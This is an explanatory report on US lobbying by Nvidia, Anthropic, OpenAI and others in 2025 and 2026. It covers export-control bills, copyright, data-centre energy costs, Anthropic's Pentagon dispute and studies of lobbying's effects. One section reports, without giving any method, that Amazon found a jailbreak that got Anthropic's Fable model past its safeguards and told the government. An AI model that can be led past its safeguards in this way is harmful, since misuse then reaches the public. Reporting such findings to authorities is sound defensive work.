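The table shows where the two companies' reports name each measure. Three of the bodies it lists are part of the White House: the National Security Council (NSC), the National Economic Council (NEC) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A dash means the coverage cited for that quarter doesn't name the bodies contacted.

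| Measure | Company | Quarters include | Bodies contacted | Publicly stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Nvidia | Q1 2025 | Congress, Commerce, Treasury, NSC, NEC, OSTP | Against tighter controls on China (The Korea Times) |
| | Anthropic | Q3 2025, Q2 2026 | Congress, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury (Q2 2026) | For strict conditions on overseas data centres (Export Compliance Daily) |
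| GAIN AI Act | Nvidia | Not by name in Q4 2025 | – | Against (Eastland) |
| | Anthropic | Q3 2025 | – | For tighter controls in general (Export Compliance Daily) |
| Chip Security Act | Nvidia | Q3 2025 to Q1 2026 | Congress, Commerce, Treasury, NSC, NEC, OSTP (Q1 2026) | Against kill switches and backdoors (Export Compliance Daily) |
| | Anthropic | Q2 2026 | Congress, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury | For measures against smuggling (Export Compliance Daily) |
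| AI OVERWATCH Act | Nvidia | Q1 2026 | Congress, Commerce, Treasury, NSC, NEC, OSTP | Against tighter controls on China (The Korea Times) |
| | Anthropic | Q2 and Q3 2026 | Congress, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury (Q2 2026) | For tighter controls in general (Export Compliance Daily) |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nvidia | Q1 2026 | Congress, Commerce, Treasury, NSC, NEC, OSTP | Against curbs on remote access (The Korea Times) |
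| | Anthropic | Not in Q2 2026 | – | – |
| MATCH Act | Nvidia | Not in Q1 2026 | – | – |
| | Anthropic | Q2 2026 | Congress, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury | For tighter controls in general (Export Compliance Daily) |

Anthropic's entries for the third quarter of 2025 come from Axios and Legis1, and its entry for the third quarter of 2026 comes from Infobae and UA.News. All other entries come from the companies' own reports, except Nvidia's entries for the second half of 2025.

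Several of the public positions in the last column are general. Anthropic called for tighter controls in March 2025, before Congress had taken up most of these bills, so that call shows the company's general position but not its view of particular clauses. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 lists the AI OVERWATCH Act under "export controls and distillation", which shows that its interest in the bill goes beyond chips. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which a Chinese company can do without any restricted hardware.

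There is better evidence that Nvidia's lobbyists argued for its public position. The Korea Times, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia was among the strongest opponents in Washington of curbs on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The sponsor of the GAIN AI Act says Nvidia pressed him to drop the bill. By the test applied to the safety bills, lobbying was consistent with public position in both cases.

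### How Nvidia's reports changed from 2025 to 2026

Nvidia's first in-house report, for the first quarter of 2025, listed no pending bills. Its trade page listed the AI Diffusion Rule, amendments to the main export regulations and the 2018 law that authorizes them. On each of the other four pages, Nvidia wrote that there was no specific legislation "introduced or pending" that quarter.

A year later Nvidia still listed the 2018 law and the export regulations, but it had replaced the Diffusion Rule with the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the defence policy bill for 2027. The change reflects the political threats to Nvidia's sales. In early 2025 the main one was a rule that the new administration could withdraw. By 2026 the administration was approving sales to China, and members of Congress who disagreed were trying to stop them by law.

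The offices that Nvidia contacted hardly changed:

| Body outside Congress | Subjects in Q1 2026 | Change since Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Trade, computing, labour and competition | None |
| National Security Council | Trade, computing | None |
| National Economic Council | Trade, computing, labour and competition | None |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Trade, computing, labour and competition, energy | Energy added |
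| Treasury Department | Trade | None |
| Energy Department | Energy | None |
| Defense Department | Defence | New |

The National Security Council advises the president and coordinates the departments on security policy, which makes it a natural place to lobby on exports to China. Nvidia had listed the council and the Treasury as contacts on trade, but this access didn't guarantee the result it wanted. Eastland reported that in November 2026 the two bodies directed the Commerce Department to issue a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

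The entry for the Commerce Department can cover very different kinds of contact. In early 2026 the department showed Nvidia the conditions it planned to attach to H200 sales. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese customers for comments, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, passed these on in a call with US agencies. This account comes from a Khaleej Times report on a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony. The department says it has long consulted licence applicants about proposed conditions.

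Two people familiar with Teter's contacts also told CBS News that he sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, several times a day. Teter isn't among the five lobbyists in Nvidia's report for early 2026, and Nvidia has to list him only if he meets the 20 percent test. Because Nvidia uses Method C, its total includes the cost of his calls to Lutnick but generally not of those to Kessler.

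Nvidia also works through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose board includes Teter. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million that Teter helped run there. According to the article, the association spent $1.8 million in 2025 and Nvidia spent nearly $5 million, less than $7 million together. The larger total must include other years or other spending, and it may count Nvidia's dues twice.

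A former official of the association, speaking anonymously, told CBS News that Nvidia overruled even mild wording, such as a line recognising lawmakers' national security concerns. This single account is weak evidence. Nvidia replied that Teter is "forthright" and respectful, and the association didn't comment. The group clearly opposes tighter controls, and it lets Nvidia make its arguments to Congress in the name of an entire industry.

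### The GAIN AI Act and the 2025 defence bill

Congress rarely passes a standalone bill on chip exports, so supporters try to attach such bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which nearly always becomes law. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried this with the GAIN AI Act.

Nvidia led a lobbying effort against the measure, which Huang told reporters at the Capitol was "detrimental" to the United States. The White House also opposed it and lobbied Congress directly, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. By 3 December 2025, two days before the defence bill was due for release, lawmakers had left the measure out. Because Nvidia and the White House both opposed it, the outcome can't show which of them had more influence.

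Nvidia's reports show very little of this. Its fourth-quarter report, as copied by Quiver Quantitative, doesn't name the GAIN AI Act. It lists the defence bill "including S.A. 3505," a Senate amendment, without giving the amendment's title or describing it. The amendment may be the GAIN AI Act, but readers would have to check congressional records to find out. An $80,000 report filed for Nvidia the previous quarter, also on Quiver Quantitative, lists the defence bill only for "issues related to artificial intelligence." Anthropic listed the GAIN AI Act by name.

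Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain from the bill. Both buy Nvidia's chips in bulk for their cloud businesses, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese customers. It would also have restricted them little abroad, because it covered sales only to China and other embargoed countries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule could have limited the chips they installed in their own data centres around the world. Transport Topics described the bill's exclusion as a loss for "some American hyperscalers," meaning the largest cloud companies, and for Nvidia's biggest customers. Microsoft and Amazon fit both descriptions. This is good evidence that they had an interest in the bill, but weaker evidence of what either company asked Congress to do.

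A year later Huang told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill that would have required that. Huang said he didn't know the bill's details and didn't recall calling it detrimental. Banks's numbers are roughly right, but they cover more than his bill. Nvidia reported spending $4.92 million on all its lobbying in 2025, and CBS News counted 34 Nvidia lobbyists that year, most of whom must have worked for outside firms.

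### Where the measures stood in December 2026

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | The Trump administration doesn't enforce it and has moved to rescind it |
| GAIN AI Act | Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill, and Banks now backs the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Chip Security Act | Congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the 2026 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Same, with a ban on Blackwell-class sales and limits on remote access |
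| MATCH Act | Same, with softer rules on servicing machines already in China |
| Remote Access Security Act | The House has passed it, but it isn't among the bills cleared for the defence package |

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills their last required approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. The GAIN AI Act had failed at the same stage exactly a year earlier.

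The White House lobbied against the chip measure in 2025. In 2026, however, it added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act and gave lawmakers technical comments on the MATCH Act, though as of early November it had endorsed neither bill, according to The Korea Times. President Trump had also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips.

US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

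The industry won one late change to the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped ASML and similar companies from sending staff to maintain restricted machines in China, but the bill now lets them do so with US permission. The remote-access question is partly settled without a new law. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff. In some cases, an operator also needs a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has.

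The House and Senate still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

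## Copyright, energy and dealings with federal agencies

AI companies also lobby for freedom to train on copyrighted works, faster connections to the electricity grid, and government contracts and research money. The first subject page of Anthropic's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 has 16 entries, five of which concern electricity, permits, government purchasing or federal spending. In March 2025 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, took a similar list of priorities to the White House. It included preemption of state laws, freedom to train AI on copyrighted material, investment in infrastructure and wider government use of AI, according to the Revolving Door Project.

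### Copyright

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. They generally argue that this is fair use, an exception in US law that lets people copy protected works without permission for some purposes. Musicians, artists, publishers and others disagree, and by early 2026 they had filed at least 41 lawsuits against AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government. Congress could settle the question either way. It could also require developers to disclose what they trained on, which would help rights holders decide whether to sue.

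In December 2025 Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training data set, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). Gray said AI companies were working with rights holders more, citing OpenAI's contract with The Associated Press. He wanted lawmakers to focus on particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes.

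In the same quarter, copyright appeared on two of the three subject pages in OpenAI's federal report. The page on intellectual property lists contact only with Congress. The other also lists the White House, but it covers cloud computing and cybersecurity too, so the White House contact may not have concerned copyright. The Commerce Department, which includes the Patent and Trademark Office, appears only on the page that doesn't mention copyright. OpenAI listed copyright again in each of the first three quarters of 2026, according to Axios and UA.News.

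The late 2025 entries give no bill number, so OpenAI's lobbyists could have asked Congress to write fair use for AI training into law, to leave the question to the courts or to reject disclosure rules. Gray's testimony is consistent with all three, and he gave it in public to a state legislature, so it can't show what the company asked for in Washington. The case is therefore undeterminable under the test applied to the safety bills.

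Music and publishing groups lobby on the other side. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) paid outside firms just over $1 million for AI-related work in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple, Anthropic or the chipmaker AMD did. In the last quarter of 2025, a trade association for scientific and medical publishers hired a Washington firm, Radius Advocacy, as more people turned to chatbots for medical advice.

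Both sides appeal to the national interest. Lehane's list presented OpenAI's requests as a way to stay ahead of China. Mitch Glazier, who runs the RIAA, told Bloomberg Government that weaker protection would mean "giving away American IP to the rest of the world." He said the administration's views on the industry's issues had gone through "a grand evolution" between May and December 2025. He was judging the results of his own lobbying and gave no example of a decision that changed.

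OpenAI's $2.99 million for 2025 covered every subject it lobbied on, so the RIAA may have spent more than OpenAI on AI and copyright. But the RIAA's $1 million may include fees for other music industry business. Three larger companies, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also reported lobbying on copyright in early 2026, according to Axios.

### Permits, grid connections and federal money

According to a Senate resolution summarised by Congress.wiki (2026), US data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than 4 percent of the national total, and could use about 12 percent by 2028.

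A company that wants to build a large data centre needs permits for the site, and often for new power lines or a power plant. It also needs a grid connection, known as interconnection. The utility studies whether its existing lines and plants can carry the extra load, then builds whatever it has to add. Alex Vogel, whose firm lobbies for Nvidia, described getting data centres up and running as "hand-to-hand combat." Expensive chips may sit idle until the grid work is finished, so a quicker permit or connection can be worth far more to the company than the lobbying costs.

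Anthropic's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 lists "Supply Chain, Interconnection, Permitting" and, separately, energy infrastructure. Its second-quarter report has a separate page for energy, listing three lobbyists who contacted only Congress. In both quarters the company also lobbied on funding for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in scientific research. More funding could bring more federal customers for models like Claude.

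OpenAI lists only "cloud computing and infrastructure" in its own entries. Akin Gump, one of its outside firms, listed data centres in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. In April, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) connected OpenAI's hiring of lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google to fights over data centres and energy use. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, more than tripled its lobbying spending, from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 a year later.

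### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Utilities often charge all their customers for new equipment. Suppose a utility with 500,000 customers spends $100 million on lines and a substation for one data centre. If it divides the cost evenly, each customer pays $200, including households that get nothing from the project.

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat, introduced the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) on 18 June. It proposes a standard under which the data centre in this example would pay the whole $100 million. The customer would pay the full additional cost of any power plants, transmission lines or local equipment needed to serve it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). It would also have to provide financial guarantees to protect everyone else if it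 cancels the project after the utility has started building.

The bill first covered any non-residential site with peak demand of at least 100 megawatts, but the committee narrowed it to data centres before approving it 52 to 0 in July. The House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026).

The House bill on data center electricity costs would require state regulators to consider the standard and reach a decision, generally within two years, but they could decline to adopt it. The standard would apply only to new electricity agreements, according to ConsumerAffairs' *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*. Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, called this "basically a voluntary structure," according to ExecutiveGov's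 *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* (2026). The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change that states had already begun, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026).

Most of the public positions below come from Davidson (2026), in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*.

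| Organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Google | Endorsed the first version, and had not publicly changed their positions by 22 July |
| Data Center Coalition | Backed the first version, then objected that the narrower one singled out its industry |
| American Iron and Steel Institute, Industrial Energy Consumers of America | Endorsed the narrower version, which leaves out steel mills and other factories |
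| Food & Water Watch | Opposes the bill |
| Anthropic | Listed the bill in its report for the third quarter of 2026, which doesn't give a side |

Microsoft and Google risked little by endorsing a bill that could raise their costs. Major cloud and AI companies had already signed a pledge on 4 March 2026 to accept separate electricity rates and pay for the capacity built for them, whether or not they used the power. A company that kept the pledge would pay roughly what the bill's standard requires anyway. Supporting the bill could also reduce local opposition to new data centres, which threatens construction schedules more than the price of a substation does.

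The standard would not cover every way that data centres raise bills. Food & Water Watch's *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* (2026) argues that data centres' demand for natural gas could raise fuel and electricity prices for everyone, and that the bill does nothing about this. The household in the example would avoid the $200 but could still pay more for each unit of power.

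### The Pentagon and Anthropic's acceptable use policy

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, even when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of the technology without those limits.

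On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth issued a formal decision that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

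The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the first law applies only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not to a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

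On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

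The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude, although other agencies can still use it. In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

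### The June controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Mythos is the more powerful model, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards for public use. The department was worried about jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon had found one that worked on Fable and told the government, according to a CNN report relayed by NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

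The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic blocked everyone to make sure it complied, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In late June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

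MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* lists the commitments Anthropic made as the controls ended. The company promised to add classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful requests), give the government access to models and safety measures before release, share information about jailbreaks and misuse, and put resources into joint safety research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

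### What Anthropic's reports show about the two disputes

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects linked to the Pentagon dispute | Defence procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policy; the same policy in the annual defence bills | The same procurement entry; two bills on military AI; renewal of the Defense Production Act |
| Subjects linked to the June controls | None, since the controls came later | General entries on export controls, cybersecurity and AI oversight |
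| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office | The same, plus the Commerce and Treasury departments |
| Lobbyists on the relevant pages | All seven | All seven |

The Pentagon dispute is evident in both reports. In the first quarter, Anthropic also connected its acceptable use policy to the annual defence policy and spending bills. Congress could use either bill to limit what the Pentagon may demand from suppliers, or to support the Pentagon's position. The Defense Production Act, which appears in the second-quarter report, lets the president require companies to prioritise national defence orders. This is an obvious concern for Anthropic because it had refused the Pentagon's terms.

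But neither report lists any contact with the Defense Department. One of the seven lobbyists, Justin Maturo, had been a special assistant there until January 2025, so the team at least knew the building. Several explanations are possible:

- The lobbyists may have worked only on Congress and the White House while executives and lawyers dealt with the Pentagon. A company has to list only the agencies that its own lobbyists contacted.
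- Contracting officers are usually career staff, whom the act doesn't cover.
- The act exempts communications with an agency about a court case, which Anthropic's lawsuits made relevant from March. It also exempts anything a company can't report without illegally disclosing information, which could apply to talks about classified systems.
- Ballard Partners, which Anthropic hired by April for defence procurement, may have made the contacts in the second quarter.

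Anthropic's report for the second quarter does not mention Fable, Mythos or the June order that took them offline. Anthropic signed the report on 20 July, nearly three weeks after those controls ended. The official guidance would have called for naming the order if the company's lobbyists worked on it, but not if they left it to others.

The best evidence that they did work on it is the Commerce Department's listing among the bodies contacted. In the first quarter, Anthropic had listed the AI Diffusion Rule, which that department administered, but reported no contact with the department. Axios connected Anthropic's lobbying that quarter with the controls. But the Commerce entry appears on pages that also list three chip export bills, and a single meeting in April about any of those bills would have produced the same entry. The Treasury is also newly listed, but it does not run the export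 controls.

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, reportedly led the negotiations after taking over from chief executive Dario Amodei. Neither is a registered lobbyist for the company, which is unsurprising given the 20 percent test and how short the dispute was. It shut down the company's best products but lasted only from 12 June, the day of the order, to 30 June, when the government lifted it. That period included 13 of the quarter's 65 weekdays, so someone who did nothing but negotiate throughout would have spent exactly 20 percent of the quarter's weekdays on it. Brown joined partway through, so he would have fallen short unless he did other lobbying that quarter.

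The reports also can't show who proposed the new safeguards, what the government asked for first or what Anthropic refused. They don't show whether the two disputes affected each other, for example whether officials raised the Pentagon's complaints during the talks about Fable. Amazon's role would be just as hard to trace, because a general entry on AI or cybersecurity would cover its warning to the government.

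### OpenAI's contracts and model releases

After the government banned Anthropic's tools in February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the military's classified systems. OpenAI already had a Pentagon contract, won in June 2025 and worth up to $200 million. That maximum is only about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but a bank or hospital may trust a model more if the Pentagon uses it. Tony Samp, who lobbied for OpenAI at DLA Piper, told the Financial Times that the government was "a public validator of new technology approaches," according to PYMNTS.

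OpenAI's reports contain very little about this business. In the first quarter of 2026, when it made the classified agreement, it reported lobbying on AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. Anthropic reported lobbying on procurement in the same quarter. OpenAI could negotiate its contracts with officials the act doesn't cover, so the difference doesn't show that it worked less hard for them. Anthropic needed allies in Congress and the White House because it wanted to overturn a cabinet secretary's decision.

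OpenAI reported contacting the White House and the Commerce Department in both late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The later report omitted the Labor Department and added the State Department and the Small Business Administration. Neither report lists the Defense Department, which is also missing from Anthropic's. The Small Business Administration is a surprising addition because OpenAI had been lobbying on copyright and the safety of advanced models, and none of the subjects it reported that quarter explains the contact.

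OpenAI also had a model release delayed in June, when it initially limited GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. It warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default." OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy as its lobbying subjects for that quarter, but did not specifically mention model releases. The cybersecurity assessments it listed in the third quarter could be a response to this delay as well as to the Hugging Face incident.

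Altman has also urged the administration to take a 1 to 5 percent stake in OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project. This would make the government a part-owner of a company whose models it tests and buys. If OpenAI has lobbied for the idea, that work would fall under the general AI entries in its lobbying reports.

Some dealings with agencies do not count as lobbying. Infobae reported that the Federal Trade Commission sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI for information on safety incidents and privacy policies. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts answers to a subpoena, so the two companies could respond without listing the commission as an agency they had contacted.

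## What the spending shows about influence

Lobbying reports show that spending rose, but they don show what the spending achieved. Critics of the AI industry treat the increase as evidence that companies are buying policy. Issue One wrote in July 2026 that powerful corporations were "buying their way into the room and rewriting the rules to protect themselves." Public Citizen wrote that the surge in AI lobbyists had "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." The companies and their lobbyists reply that they explain a new technology to officials who need the help.

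### From spending to policy

Lobbying money changes policy only if it gets a company access to officials, the access changes what some of them do, and that change is large enough to alter a law or a decision.

Issue One's best examples of access involve the White House. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both got seats on the White House's AI advisory council. Issue One says the White House also intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. But chief executives have ways to get access besides lobbying. Technology executives have given millions to President Trump's East Wing project, according to Bloomberg Government. A president might also want to hear from the head of one of the world's largest companies even if it employed no lobbyists.

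Public Citizen's claim is about the last step, the effect on policy. It found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 168 percent from 2022 to 2025, while Congress passed no meaningful regulation. But its data also show that AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022, and Congress didn't regulate AI then either. The absence of a law is therefore weak evidence that lobbyists prevented one. The earlier period doesn't refute the claim, though, because there was less public pressure to act before ChatGPT.

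Public Citizen also found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairings on AI in 2025. These clients include News Corp and other media companies, whose copyright interests can conflict with those of AI developers.

### Threats, allies and defeats

Companies may spend more on lobbying because they are in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by 86 percent in the quarter when the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. Its spending increased as its position got worse, but that correlation doesn't show that lobbying hurt the company. Similarly, a company may get what it wants after spending more without the lobbying being the cause.

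Others may want the same outcome as a company, as when the White House joined Nvidia in opposing the GAIN AI Act. Lobbying might still change the outcome when officials already agree with the company. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) argues that most lobbying consists of working with allies in government. The officials can set the agenda and talk to colleagues, while the interest groups have more staff time for research and publicity.

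The industry's defeats are also easy to forget. The freeze on state AI laws failed in the Senate, and congressional leaders agreed to put two chip export bills of the kind Nvidia opposes into the 2026 defence bill soon after the company's record quarter for lobbying spending. In June 2026, the industry began lobbying Congress harder for federal rules barely a day after Trump signed his order on model testing, according to Semafor. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms, and some Republicans didn't want to give AI companies a win of any kind. By July, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) described the industry's federal push as "foundering." OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all set spending records that quarter, but Congress still hasn't preempted state AI laws.

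Congress has passed neither preemption of state laws nor binding safety rules. That is a defeat for a company that mainly wanted a single national standard, but a company that mainly wanted to avoid federal regulation got what it wanted.

### What studies of lobbying have found

The largest study of whether money wins lobbying fights is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). It covers 98 federal policy issues, chosen at random from those that interest groups were working on and followed for four years from 1999. Random selection matters because famous cases tend to be those where money was conspicuous. The study included more than 300 interviews and data on about 1,200 organisations.

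Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, and the side that spent more on lobbying won only 52 percent of the time. One reason is that poor citizen groups often worked with rich companies, so money was divided fairly evenly between the sides.

Leech and colleagues describe a well-funded campaign that failed. In 1999 telephone companies began a new push to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. They had the support of nearly 100 groups, a former White House counsel as a lobbyist and no organised opposition. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with only two votes against. The Senate had other priorities, and a last-minute attempt to attach the measure to a spending bill ended in a veto. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had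 made the tax cut affordable was gone.

The 60 percent figure can make lobbying look weaker than it is, though. When a campaign to change policy fails, those who lobbied against the change have succeeded. Existing policy may also reflect lobbying from years earlier, which a four-year study would miss. The data are also old, and *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, returns to the same 98 issues and examines whether the findings still hold.

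*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) found that lobbying barely affects whether a policy passes but can still be very profitable. The study covers 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which only 45 became law. The 559 companies and associations in the study spent $607.9 million on lobbying. Because one policy can appear in several bills, Kang tracked individual provisions instead of whole bills.

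Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of 0.05 percentage points. A group would have to spend at least $3 million to move the chance by 1.2 points, even if nobody else lobbied. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group with a stake in it, and a 1.2-point improvement in the chance of gaining $500 million is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million spent. After accounting for how rival groups would respond, Kang put the average return on lobbying at 137 to 152 percent.

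Those returns are estimates from a model. Lobbying reports don't divide spending by policy, so Kang inferred the division by assuming that groups spend until another dollar of lobbying would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit. If companies misjudge what lobbying is worth, the estimates will be wrong. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) adds that interest groups might keep some policies off the agenda, an effect the study doesn't measure.

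The two studies are compatible, because a sample of 98 issues is far too small to detect an effect of one percentage point, let alone a few hundredths of a point. An effect that small can still justify a large budget when the stakes are high enough. The H20 restriction threatened $8 billion of Nvidia's sales, so raising the chance of keeping them by 0.1 percentage points would have been worth $8 million in expected revenue, more than Nvidia spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

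Lobbying can have a much larger effect on a single bill. Meng and Rode (2019) studied the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. They used betting odds on the bill's passage to see whether each company's share price rose or fell as passage became more likely. This indicated whether investors expected the company to gain or lose from the bill, and the researchers compared it with the company's lobbying. They calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

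The companies that expected to gain from the climate bill outspent those that expected to lose, but the expected losers lobbied more effectively. If AI policy works the same way, a company trying to stop a safety bill would get more for its money than one trying to pass a preemption bill. That assumption is highly uncertain, since the estimate comes from one bill in another industry. None of the three studies covers AI, and all of them concern Congress, whereas agencies made some of the decisions that matter most to AI companies, such as those on chip licences and the June controls on Anthropic's models.

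### How experts say AI companies influence policy

The most detailed study of influence on US AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It relies on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were with experts at European or British organisations. The researchers deliberately did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

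They asked about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. By that definition, influence alone isn't capture. The table shows the channels of influence experts named most often and how much of each a lobbying report would cover.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves | Coverage in lobbying reports |
|---|---|---|---|
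| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | Only work connected with lobbying contacts |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | The main subject of the reports |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers and think tanks that officials listen to | Generally none |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials learn about AI systems | Generally none |
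| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to the industry | None |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage | Generally none |

Companies can set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that later becomes the model for a law. One expert thought companies preferred to argue about technical details, where they know more than the government does.

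Experts in four interviews considered donations and gifts important. One said that when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised in 2023 to fund like-minded candidates, many elected officials interpreted the promise as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, the promise may have had some effect before the firm spent anything.

Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They were mostly concerned about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed whether large companies might use strict rules to keep out competitors.

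The counts show which channels experts noticed, not how well each one worked. Interviewers showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before most of the growth in the newer companies' spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported only $440,000 of in-house lobbying in the first quarter of 2024. The industry influence that already worried experts must therefore have come from the incumbents, or through channels that cost little or don't appear in the reports.

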